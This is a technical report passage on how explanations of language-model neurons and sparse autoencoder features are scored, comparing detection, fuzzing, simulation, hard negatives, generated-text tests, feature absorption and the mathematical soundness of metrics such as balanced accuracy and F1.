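One way to stop hits from making up for false alarms is to combine the two rates differently. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, give a judge four active and four inactive passages per feature, each 128 tokens long. They record the share of active passages that match the explanation, r⁺, and the share of inactive ones that the judge correctly rejects, r⁻. A feature's score is the harmonic mean of the two,

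I = 2r⁺r⁻ / (r⁺ + r⁻)

which is zero if either rate is zero. An explanation so vague that it fits everything gets 0 here and 0.5 in balanced accuracy. If it fits every active passage and three of the four inactive ones, it gets 0.4 here and 0.625 in balanced accuracy.

Guessing by coin flip scores about 0.43 on this measure on average, not 0.5, because uneven results pull a harmonic mean down. The test also uses only four inactive passages, so an explanation that wrongly accepts 5 percent of such passages will still correctly reject all four 81 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues average over 1,000 features for each type of SAE, which is enough to compare types but not to tell a user how far to trust the label on one feature.

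### Agreement with people, and the price

To check the scores against human judgment, Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 explanations fit a total of 700 passages. The four-point scale ran from "not related to the text" to a full description of which tokens activate. The researchers also computed correlations among the automatic scores for 800 explanations. All correlations in the table are Spearman rank correlations, and the costs are for 100 passages per feature.

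| Test | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with simulation | Cost per 100,000 features, Llama 3.1 70B | Cost per 100,000 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.75 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.44 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.15 | not given | not given |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.28 | about $50, with a small encoder | – |
| Simulation | 0.60 | – | $3,600 to $18,700 | $31,500 to $219,100 |

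The lower simulation prices are for predicting all tokens at once. Claude and Llama gave similar detection and fuzzing scores, but Claude was a better simulator. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the price of detection using Llama with the price of simulation using Claude, which is more than fifty times higher.

Fuzzing agrees with simulation much better than detection does, because fuzzing and simulation both depend on finding the right token. Detection is closer to embedding (0.71), which also concerns whole passages. The human ratings may similarly favor fuzzing because the top rating requires the explanation to account for the tokens. The ratings also seem better at catching misses than false alarms, because the raters judged how well an explanation fit a passage, not how much other text it would fit.

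Large disagreements between scores tend to have an identifiable cause. For a feature that fires mostly on "is", an explanation about linking verbs in a formal or descriptive tone scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could identify the marked word as a linking verb, but 0.43 on detection, because plenty of text contains such verbs. A feature for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to predict which part of the address was active. An explanation about logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation, because the simulator could identify the word "plus", but 0.43 on embedding, because the embedding of a sentence with "plus" isn't especially close to that of the explanation.

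The scores are also noisy. Van der Ben and colleagues rescored the same features after changing one part of the procedure at a time, then computed the share of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between features. A share of 1 means perfectly repeatable scores. When they changed only the wording of the explanations, the share for detection was 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.93 on Apertus-8B. When they drew a new random sample of active passages, it fell to 0.18 and 0.07, and the ten best features in one sample did not reliably overlap with the ten best in another. They call detection the most stable of the scores they tested and fuzzing unreliable. Rewording the explanations was enough to lower the share for fuzzing to 0.24 and 0.27.

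Fuzzing's repeatability of 0.27 is hard to reconcile with its correlation of 0.69 with human ratings. A score's correlation with anything can't be much higher than the square root of its own repeatability, which here is 0.52. Fuzzing must have been more repeatable in the study by Paulo and colleagues. The amount of text is probably one reason, since van der Ben and colleagues drew their passages from 320,000 tokens per collection of text instead of 10 million. In 320,000 tokens, a feature with a base rate of 0.01 percent is active about 32 times.

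### Where "active" begins

Paulo and colleagues count a feature as active whenever its activation is above zero. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) count a neuron as firing only above half of its highest observed activation. The choice of cutoff changes both error rates for the same explanation. For the Arabic script feature from the start of this report, counting only strong activations would raise the hit rate of "Arabic script" from 81 percent to 98 percent. But Arabic text on which the feature fires weakly would count as inactive, so the explanation would raise more false alarms.

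Neuron activations are seldom exactly zero, so a yes-or-no test needs some cutoff above zero. Paulo and colleagues counted a neuron as active only when it was among the most active on a token. In Gemma 2 9B, the median detection score was 0.57 when they kept the top 256 neurons and 0.59 when they kept the top 32, both far below the 0.74 for SAE features.

A test also has to handle a neuron's negative activations. Suppose a neuron is strongly positive on French and equally often strongly negative on computer code. If the test sets negative values to zero, as OpenAI's did, the explanation "French text" can get a perfect score even though it leaves out the code. If the test counts any large value as active, whatever its sign, the same explanation misses half of the active cases. Writing and scoring a separate explanation for each sign avoids both problems but doubles the work.

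### How long the passages are

In a detection test, a longer passage gives the feature more chances to fire and a bad explanation more chances to raise a false alarm. For example, the "stop" feature from earlier fires only after a negation, so its broad explanation, "the word stop", wrongly accepts any inactive passage that contains an ordinary "stop". Ordinary uses make up 0.09 percent of tokens. The results below assume that these uses occur independently of one another.

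| Passage length | False-alarm rate on random inactive passages | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tokens | 1.5% | 0.992 |
| 32 tokens | 2.8% | 0.986 |
| 128 tokens | 10.9% | 0.946 |

The explanation's precision on natural text stays at 10 to 11 percent as passages get longer, because longer passages are also more likely to contain a real activation. Passage length changes only how well the test exposes the fault, so scores from 32-token passages and from the 128-token passages of Wang and colleagues shouldn't be ranked together.

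Short passages also limit which features can score well. Paulo and colleagues expect their method to describe most features adequately from 32 tokens, but not those that depend on longer text. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) found lower detection and fuzzing scores for features that fire on many different tokens and for features that tend to fire several times in one passage. They suggest using these two statistics as proxies for the scores because they take little compute. The pattern suggests that high scores go disproportionately to features tied to a few particular words, which are the easiest to describe in a phrase but not necessarily the ones a researcher most wants to find.

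### Inactive passages that resemble active ones

A scorer can reject nearly all random inactive passages without information about whether a feature fires on a token everywhere or only in a certain context. Hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the explained concept but don't activate the feature, test this distinction directly.

EleutherAI suggested finding them through other features. As SAEs grow, one broad feature often splits into several specific ones with similar directions, so text that activates a feature's neighbor is likely to be on a similar subject. But neighbors often activate together, so a passage chosen for the neighbor may activate the original feature too, a problem EleutherAI hadn't fully dealt with in 2024.

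The hard negatives in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoid this because the tested feature is inactive on all of them. The AUROC figures below are averages over 100 randomly chosen features per model. A Qwen model wrote the explanations, and a Mistral model scored them.

| Model | Random inactive passages | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 |
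| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |

The active passages are the same in both columns, so the whole drop comes from changing the inactive ones. For Gemma-2-9B, the scorer ranked an active passage above a random inactive one about five times in six, but above a hard negative only two times in three. Across all eight models compared, scores fell from 0.72–0.83 with random inactive passages to 0.64–0.71 with hard negatives. When the explainer and scorer swapped roles, scores fell from 0.70–0.79 to 0.64–0.71.

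Hard negatives also eliminate the clear 0.08 lead that Gemma's explanations have over GPT-2's with random passages. Much of Gemma's apparent advantage came from distinguishing the feature's general subject from unrelated text, which is the easy part of the task.

Hard negatives are rare in ordinary text, so the false-alarm rate on them isn't the rate a user would see there. It measures how specific an explanation is, and estimating precision would also require knowing how common these similar passages are. The method can only find confusions for which the SAE has a neighboring feature. If no neighbor fires on ordinary uses of "stop", the test may never include such a use.

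People can use a good explanation to make this kind of distinction, at least for strong activations. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators saw an explanation and two similar texts, one that strongly activated the feature and one with zero activation, and picked the active one. With explanations from the best method, they averaged 43.67 correct out of 50, or 87 percent. Accuracy at choosing between two texts estimates the same quantity as AUROC. But the active texts were all strong examples, so this result isn't comparable to the 0.64 to 0.71 above, which includes weak activations.

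The choice of features can affect scores as much as the choice of passages. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also tested the 100 features whose removal most harmed each model's predictions. In GPT-2, their explanations scored 0.470 against random passages, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.665 with the explainer and scorer swapped. The paper attributes the problem to one dominant direction in the model's internal state, which the SAE rebuilds from many partly aligned features. When the researchers trained an SAE with that direction removed, the top 100 features scored 0.727, and 0.715 with the swap. In Llama-3.1-8B, the most important features scored well without this change, at 0.835, so important features aren't always hard to explain.

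### Explanations that a program can check

Applying an English explanation to text requires a language model, and even at the prices above, running one over enough text to find rare false alarms for millions of features is too expensive. Neuron to Graph avoids this by writing explanations as token patterns, which an ordinary program can match against any amount of text.

Foote and colleagues start from passages that strongly activate a neuron. They find the token with the highest activation and remove everything before it, then restore earlier tokens one at a time until the activation reaches at least half its original value. Next they replace each remaining context token with padding to see which ones the activation depends on. They use a small language model to generate substitutes for those tokens and keep the substitutes that preserve at least half the activation. They store the resulting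 sequences in a tree. To predict a new token's activation, the program looks for that token in the tree and checks backwards through the text for the required context. One tree describes a neuron that fires on "except" after certain other words.

They built a tree for each of the more than 18,000 neurons in a six-layer model, which took about 48 hours on a single graphics processor. They then computed precision, recall and F1 token by token, without a scorer. The passages used to build and test each tree all came from the 20 that activated its neuron most strongly, so the results give little evidence about weak activations.

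Gao and colleagues adapted the method to SAE features and fixed that limitation. They build patterns from up to 16 randomly chosen nonzero activations of any strength and measure recall on another 16. Some positions in a pattern are wildcards that match any token, and a pattern can also depend on a token's absolute position. They measure precision by finding text that matches the pattern and checking whether the feature fires there. In the "stop" example, every ordinary "stop" that a pattern accepts would count as a false alarm, however rare the word. The calculation is exact in that no scorer can misread the explanation, but sampling error remains. With 16 test activations, a measured recall of 0.56 has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

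Gao and colleagues measured both recall and precision, so they could see an effect that a single score could have hidden. They compared TopK SAEs with ReLU SAEs, which keep every positive value, at the same size and similar sparsity. Patterns for TopK features had more than 1.5 times the recall of patterns for ReLU features and over 0.9 times the precision. They take this as evidence that TopK features have fewer spurious activations. In effect, the TopK rule raises the cutoff for "active" inside the SAE, and no simple pattern would have predicted many of the activations it removes.

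They also replaced the SAE's activations with the values that the patterns predicted, rescaled for each feature, and measured how well GPT-2 still predicted text. This test weights misses and false alarms by how much they harm the model's output, which avoids having to choose between measures such as F1 and balanced accuracy. The patterns preserved more of GPT-2's performance than two-token sequences alone, and results were better for SAEs with more features and fewer active at once.

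Gao and colleagues say that matching token patterns captures "only very simple patterns". A feature for sarcasm could have an excellent English description but no useful token pattern, so low recall here may reflect the limits of patterns rather than a fault in the feature. Patterns can also score misleadingly well in SAEs where many features fire on a large share of all tokens, because almost any prediction of activity is right. For explanations in ordinary English, Gao and colleagues found precision extremely expensive to measure with GPT-4 as the simulator, and left cheaper ways of estimating it to future work.

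## Tests on text written to fit the explanation

False alarms are hard to find in natural text because the passages that would cause them are rare. A researcher can instead have a language model write sentences that fit an explanation, such as "days of the week". The researcher then runs the sentences through the model under study and counts how many activate the feature.

### How this differs from precision on natural text

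Every sentence in these tests is written to fit the explanation, so each one is either a hit or a false alarm, and the score is the share of hits. It resembles precision but isn't inflated by an evenly split test set.

A test on written text counts each kind of false alarm as often as the writer produces it, which may differ from how often it occurs in natural text. In the invented "stop" example, the explanation "the word stop" has a precision of 10 percent on natural text. If a language model asked for ten sentences with "stop" writes four that contain "don't stop" or "can't stop", the score is 40 percent. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* has a similar example, in which a neuron fires on "2000" and the explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". If the writer covers both years equally, half the sentences fail, however rare "2001" is in natural text. Written tests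 are therefore good for finding errors in an explanation, but they don't measure how often it would mislead someone reading natural text.

Text written to fit an explanation also can't reveal misses. An explanation of the "stop" feature that names only some of the negations would score 100 percent. These tests favor explanations that are too narrow, a bias that also shows up in formal analysis, whereas top-and-random tests favor ones that are too broad. To find misses, a researcher still needs natural text on which the feature is active.

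### The best-scoring explanations of GPT-2's neurons

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied both kinds of test to GPT-4's explanations from the OpenAI study. The researchers randomly picked 300 neurons from the top 0.6 percent, the roughly 1,700 whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8.

To look for false alarms, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and write a sentence around each one. For "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", the list included "grateful", "crucial" and "ignore". They counted the neuron as active if its activation was above zero on any token of the listed word or phrase. To look for misses, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each string fit the explanation. They checked the results by hand and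 found more than 95 percent of the sentences valid. Most mistakes involved spelling, because GPT-3.5 processes tokens rather than individual letters, so they used an ordinary program to check those cases. They also removed sentences that were wrong or ambiguous.

The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. Explanations randomly assigned to neurons had an F1 of zero. So even among the explanations that simulation scoring rated best, more than a third of the predicted activations didn't occur. The recall figure is harder to interpret because it depends on how many strings of each kind the researchers put in the test set.

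F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, but all 300 explanations had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect over such a narrow range. The result suggests that an explanation with a score of 0.95 is no more reliable than one with 0.8, but it doesn't show whether 0.8 is better than 0.2.

Some of the errors had a pattern. The neuron labeled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on", and it failed to fire on days that didn't come after "on". The label seems to describe what most often follows "on" in the neuron's top examples. Another neuron was labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but it fired about as strongly when the researchers replaced each adjective with its opposite, such as "negligible" impact with "drastic" impact. The researchers inspected 100 explanations with misses, and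 at least six had this problem with opposites. Most misses, though, came from text that was unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent concept of its own, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons.

Vague wording makes a written test harder to interpret. More than 30 percent of GPT-4's explanations contain the phrase "related to". "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover pizza toppings or all Italian food, and whoever writes the test text has to pick one reading. If the neuron then stays inactive, the writer may have picked the wrong one. Explanations about the form of words, which leave less room for interpretation, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. The paper recommends considering writing explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) has since proposed a structured language for describing features.

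The researchers also tested whether groups of neurons do better. They took the 16 neurons whose explanations were most similar to a given one and trained a linear classifier on their activations. It reached an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for a classifier trained on 16 random neurons from the same layer. Much of the improvement therefore came from training a classifier on several neurons, and choosing them by their explanations added little.

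### Better labels for the same features

A false alarm occurs when a feature doesn't fire on text that fits its explanation. This can happen because the explanation is wrong or because the feature has gaps, meaning that it responds to a recognizable kind of text but skips some instances for no apparent reason. A better explanation fixes the first problem, but a feature with gaps will cause false alarms under any explanation that doesn't list the exceptions.

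Comparing different labels for the same features shows how much the wording matters. *SAEExplainer* did this with 300 features from each of six SAEs. A language model wrote ten sentences for each label, and a sentence passed if it activated the feature above half the highest value recorded on Neuronpedia. The table gives the percentage of sentences that passed in each of the two layers tested per model.

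| Source of the label | Gemma-2-9B, layers 20 and 31 | Llama-3.1-8B, layers 15 and 25 | Gemma-2-27B, layers 10 and 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default (GPT-4o-mini) | 21 and 28 | 34 and 28 | 38 and 16 |
| GPT-5 | 39 and 49 | 54 and 47 | 35 and 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 and 49 | 56 and 50 | 44 and 19 |
| *SAEExplainer* | 46 and 55 | 58 and 52 | 54 and 27 |

Labels from stronger explainers passed more often than the default labels in most layers, sometimes nearly twice as often, so bad labels must cause many of the failures. One default label described a feature as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about HTML buttons, written to fit that label, produced an activation of zero. The feature turned out to respond to one programming language, Dart.

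The absolute numbers are low partly because the cutoff is strict. A feature that fires at 40 percent of its maximum counts as a failure. In a looser test from the same paper, a label passes if five sentences that fit it activate the feature more, on average, than five neutral ones. Between 38 and 70 percent of the default labels passed, depending on the layer.

The labels in the bottom row come from a model that the researchers trained for nearly the same task as the test. They had it propose six labels per feature, had another model write four texts for each label, and rewarded the labels whose texts activated the feature most strongly. The labels became narrower as a result. One feature's label began as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the ten sentences written to fit it passed. After two rounds of training, the label mentioned shipbuilding and commissioning,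 the Royal Navy, and ships' cancellation and fate, and all ten passed. The new label may be a much better description, but a label that named only one of several things the feature responds to could also pass every time, since the test doesn't penalize misses. When the researchers let the labeling model choose among more candidates, the pass rate rose, but the labels became worse at describing the feature's effect on the output of the model being explained.

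*SAGE* (2025) revises explanations by testing them on text written for that purpose, without training a new explainer. One language model proposes explanations, another writes the test text, and a third accepts, rejects or refines the explanations based on the resulting activations. The loop repeats until the third model accepts an explanation.

### Writing new text from examples alone

Tian and colleagues removed the explanation from the test to look for gaps in the features themselves. They searched two million tokens for text that activated a feature and kept the ten strongest examples, plus five sampled with a preference for stronger activations. Each example included ten tokens on either side of the active one. They gave GPT-4.1-mini the examples with the active tokens marked and had it write ten new texts that shared the examples' common traits and varied in the same ways. A feature's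 sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it at all. Adding an automated description to the prompt lowered that share in early trials, apparently because the descriptions were often too general.

The main experiment used a million-feature SAE trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, from Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection. The team sampled 10,000 features, and 2,061 met the conditions for testing. Most had high sensitivity, but sensitivity correlated at only 0.24 with the usual automated interpretability score, which measures how well an explanation predicts activations. Of the 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer.

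Those 82 features are about 6 percent of the high scorers, so the other 94 percent fired on more than half of the new texts. The weak correlation also has more ordinary causes. Most features scored near the top on both measures, which leaves little variation to correlate. Ten texts per feature also give a noisy estimate, since a feature that fires 85 percent of the time will often score 0.7 or 1.0. When the team examined features with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores, most looked interpretable, which suggests that their automated scores were too low.

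To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written bad imitations, the team showed annotators several real examples of a feature next to one more text, without revealing where that text came from. All 102 comparisons used features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9.

| Source of the extra text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written text that failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable", one text "unrelated" |
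| Real text that activated the feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Text written for a different feature | 16 | All "unrelated" or "weakly related" |

With only 24 real examples, a difference of four percentage points could easily be chance. Annotators therefore couldn't tell the failures from real examples, which is good evidence that most of the failures weren't bad imitations. It is weaker evidence that the feature has gaps, because the real examples might share some property that neither people nor GPT-4.1-mini noticed. In that case, the feature would be consistent but more specific than it looks.

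Some failures also came from short lead-ins. In about 30 percent of the new texts, five or fewer tokens came before the one that was supposed to activate the feature, and these texts failed more often. Eight high-scoring features fired on none of their new texts, and the team thinks short lead-ins may explain three of them.

Sensitivity fell as SAEs became wider. In Gemma Scope, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The trend remained after adjusting for how often features fire, and it also appeared in smaller SAEs of seven designs. At a fixed width, SAEs with more features active at once had higher sensitivity.

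These averages include only features that had 15 examples in two million tokens and fired on at least 90 percent of them after they were shortened. These conditions excluded 51 percent of features at a width of 65,000 and 79 percent at a million. The second condition is reasonable, because without it a feature that needs long context would seem unreliable when the test text was merely too short. But the remaining features fire more often and are probably simpler than average. If the excluded features are less reliable, the true decline is steeper than the reported one, because the widest SAEs lost the most features.

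### Why features have gaps

Feature absorption is one source of gaps. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified it in *A is for Absorption* while studying how SAEs represent the first letter of a word. In a Gemma Scope SAE, they found a feature that appeared to detect words beginning with S. It fired on most such words but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word fired instead.

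This happens because SAE training favors having few features active. Write d_S for the direction that represents "starts with S" and d_short for the rest of what the model represents about "short". An SAE can rebuild the model's state on "short" in two ways:

- with two active features, whose directions are d_S and d_short
- with one active feature, whose direction is d_S + d_short

Both ways give the same reconstruction, but the second uses one fewer feature. So the SAE learns to include the S direction in the "short" feature and to turn off the general S feature on that word. This can happen wherever one concept always appears with a more general one, as "algebra" does with "math".

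The team reproduced the effect with artificial data whose true features they knew. When four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. Then they changed the data so that feature 1, present in 5 percent of inputs, occurred only with feature 0, present in 25 percent. The SAE's version of feature 0 now fired only when feature 1 was absent. An explanation that described feature 0 perfectly would have a hit rate of 100 percent but a precision of 80 percent, because the SAE's version does not fire in the fifth of feature 0's occurrences that include feature 1.

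In the real SAE, the team checked that the model still used the missing information. Turning off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the team removed the S direction from that feature, turning it off no longer had a significant effect. So the model represents "short" as a word beginning with S, and the gap is in the SAE's description of the model.

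Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features. Both trends match what Tian and colleagues found for sensitivity. The rates Chanin and colleagues measured are probably too low, since they count only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes over. The first-letter task suits this kind of study unusually well because anybody can list the words that should activate the feature, whereas nobody has such a list for a feature about deception.

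Specific features can disappear into a general one as well. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when an SAE saves more by representing several related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, with one shared direction. Suppose that k of the concepts are present, each active feature costs λ, and the shared direction leaves an error of α² for each concept. Separate features cost kλ, while one shared feature costs λ + kα². The shared feature is cheaper when

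λ > α² · k / (k − 1)

On synthetic data, the switch occurred within 15 percent of the predicted value in all 30 settings tested. A feature's examples may then all be about fruit even though the SAE has no separate feature for apples.

Gaps can also come from the rule that decides which features are active. In a TopK SAE, a feature is inactive whenever k others have higher values, however well the text fits. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and measured how often features active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. In GPT-2, their "rare" features stayed active 65 percent of the time with k = 32 but only 50 percent with k = 128, while SAE width made almost no difference. Features that barely made the cutoff became inactive 94 percent of the time, and those farthest above it 0.6 percent. In one case, a feature ranked 128th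 of 128 fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the meaning.

These results seem to contradict those of Tian and colleagues, who found that width lowers sensitivity and that more active features raise it. Differences between the two tests could explain this. Huang and colleagues averaged the model's internal states over a whole text before applying the SAE, and their "rare" features were active on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs, which is common compared with the features discussed so far. A larger k also admits weaker features, which are the easiest to displace. Some of the dropouts may be correct, because a feature that responds to a particular word should turn off when a paraphrase removes that word.

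Adding a training penalty for features that fall behind their closest competitors on a paraphrase raised the retention of rare features in GPT-2 from 47 to 56 percent on new texts. The penalty had almost no effect on Gemma-2-9B.

### Four scores instead of one

A test on text written to fit the explanation gives a single number, which can't distinguish between problems with different causes. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines it with tests on natural text and on the model's output. It treats the feature as the predictor and the concept as the truth, whereas this report does the reverse.

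| Score | What it measures | A low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether text written from the description activates the feature more than random natural text does | The description is too vague or wrong, or the feature has gaps |
| Responsiveness | Whether natural passages that clearly contain the concept activate the feature more than passages without it | The concept has little to do with the activations |
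| Purity | Whether the natural passages with the strongest activations all contain the concept | The feature also responds to things that the description leaves out |
| Faithfulness | How much more often the model writes about the concept when researchers change the feature's activation | The feature has little effect on the output, or a different one |

Clarity and responsiveness both equal |2·AUROC − 1|, so 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. If a feature never fires on random text and ties count as half, clarity is the share of written texts on which the feature fires. Even a very weak activation counts, so clarity is much more lenient than the half-of-maximum cutoff in *SAEExplainer*. Purity is the area under the precision-recall curve with the feature as predictor, and it mostly detects activations that the description misses.

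A description that is too broad can score high on responsiveness and purity but low on clarity. For example, one feature responds to the idiom "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the natural passages that activate the feature contain the word. Clarity is low because a writer given only "belt" tends not to produce the idiom, so the problem shows up only in the written text.

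Puri and colleagues found a group of SAE features with low clarity but moderate to high scores on natural text. Across 1,000 random features of each type from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, SAE features scored higher on average than neurons on responsiveness (0.78 against 0.74) and purity (0.69 against 0.61), but lower on clarity (0.57 against 0.67). SAE features seem to be more consistent than neurons but harder to describe precisely enough for someone else to produce examples.

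Wider SAEs again did worse. With the team's own descriptions, clarity fell from 0.57 for an SAE with 16,000 features to 0.46 for one with 65,000. With Neuronpedia's default descriptions, it fell from 0.43 to 0.29. The team suspects that wider SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder for the explainer to name. Absorption would also lower clarity, and we can't tell the two causes apart from clarity alone. But much of the problem is probably the wording, because switching descriptions at 16,000 features changed clarity by 0.14, while quadrupling the width with the team's own descriptions lowered it by 0.11.

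Faithfulness averaged about 0.17 for SAE features and 0.01 for neurons. The comparison favors SAE features because the researchers scaled them relative to their maximum activation but multiplied each neuron's current activation, which changes little when that activation is near zero.

The team also checked what simulation scores select for, using existing descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and lower purity.

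## Testing the measures by mathematics and on units with known meanings

The tests described so far often give conflicting results about which explanations are good. Nobody knows what most features respond to, so looking at more features won't resolve the conflict. Researchers can instead start with a correct explanation, damage it in a controlled way, and check whether its score falls. Oikarinen and colleagues did this for 18 measures, and also tried the measures on parts of networks whose meanings were already known.

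### The comparison behind 19 methods

Oikarinen and colleagues show that 19 published methods for evaluating explanations all compute a score from two lists. The first list, a, contains one unit's activation on each input in a large set. (A unit can be a neuron, an SAE feature or any other single number that the network computes.) The second list, c, contains a 0 or 1, or a probability, for whether the explanation fits each input. The methods differ in the formula, in who or what decides whether the explanation fits, in whether an entry stands for a whole input or a smaller piece such as a token, and in which inputs they use.

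Methods that look unrelated are easy to compare when described this way. Many studies of image models show people the images that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether an explanation fits them. The result doesn't depend on the entries of c for any other images, so these studies measure only the hit rate. Network Dissection, an early method for image models, uses intersection over union (IoU), TP / (TP + FP + FN), which always ranks explanations in the same order as F1. OpenAI's simulation score is the correlation between a and c on a top-and-random sample. A detection score is the balanced accuracy of c as a prediction of a, on a sample that is half active and half inactive.

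The framework doesn't cover explanations of what a unit does to the model's output, which need different tests.

### Halving the labels and doubling them

Suppose a neuron fires on pictures of pets, and a test set consists of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" is too broad but has a perfect hit rate because it fits all three pets. "Dog" is too narrow but has perfect precision because the neuron fires on both dogs. IoU is highest for the correct explanation, at 1 for "pet", compared with 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

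Oikarinen and colleagues turn this example into two general tests, which both start from the list c for a correct explanation. The missing-labels test changes each 1 to a 0 with probability one half, to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s as before, to imitate an explanation that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both tests. The team counted a drop only if it exceeded 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

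Both checks used units from image models and two sizes of GPT-2, as well as simulated units that fire exactly when a concept is present. The simulated units had base rates from about 1 in 2 to 1 in 10,000. A measure passed only if its score fell for more than 90 percent of units in every test. The table gives the results for real units.

| Measure | Fell after halving the labels | Fell after doubling them | Verdict |
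|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Hit rate (recall) | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fail |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Correlation on a top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
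| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |

The hit rate can't fall in the extra-labels test, because extra labels can only cover more of the activations. Precision falls about half the time in the missing-labels test. Deleting labels at random removes hits and false alarms in roughly the same proportion, so precision goes up or down by chance.

The missing-labels test also helps explain why tests on written text favor narrow explanations. In those tests, c is 1 for the sentences that a language model wrote to fit the explanation and 0 for everything else, including natural text that fits it just as well. Many labels are therefore missing, so a researcher has to choose a measure that ignores missing labels, and such a measure can't show that an explanation is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest pairing precision on written text with the hit rate on natural text, as *Rigorously Assessing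 Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* did.

### Why rare features are the hard case

For an ideal unit, a little algebra shows how the extra-labels test depends on the base rate b. The explanation still catches every activation after the labels are doubled, so the hit rate H is 1. There are as many wrong labels as right ones, so the wrong ones make up a share b of all inputs. They all fall on the share 1 − b where the unit is inactive, which gives a false-alarm rate of

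F = b / (1 − b)

and therefore

balanced accuracy = (1 + 1 − F) / 2 = 1 − b / (2(1 − b)).

Half of the labels are wrong, so precision is 0.5 at every base rate, and F1 is 2 · 0.5 · 1 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.67. The correlation is

ρ = √[(1 − 2b) / (2(1 − b))]

which approaches 1/√2, about 0.71, as b gets smaller.

| Base rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.944 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
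| 1% | 0.995 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 0.9995 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 0.01% | 0.99995 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Doubling the number of positive labels from a perfect explanation makes half of its predicted activations wrong, but at a base rate of 0.01 percent its balanced accuracy is still 0.99995. AUROC has the same value because the labels are binary. Halving the number of positive labels instead lowers balanced accuracy to 0.75 at every base rate. At a base rate of 0.01 percent, this drop is 5,000 times as large as the drop from doubling.

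SAE features are this rare in practice. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* lists the average number of features active per token in 44 SAEs released by other groups. Dividing each count by the SAE's total number of features gives average base rates between 0.02 and 0.8 percent. Base rates for 32-token passages can be up to 32 times as high, which makes the problem less severe, but many features are much rarer than average.

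Random extra labels are a crude model of a broad explanation, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories, on a model that sorts images into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. They call the results essentially identical, and no verdict changed, but balanced accuracy fell for 65 percent of units, compared with none when the extra labels were random. The formula explains the difference. Each class makes up 0.1 percent of the images, so doubling the labels at random lowers balanced accuracy by 0.0005, half the smallest drop the team counted as a fall. A category containing four or more classes lowers it by at least 0.0015, which does count. The percentages in these tests therefore depend partly on an arbitrary cutoff. The underlying problem would remain with any other cutoff, because as features get rarer, the fall in balanced accuracy shrinks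 toward zero, while the fall in F1 stays at one third.

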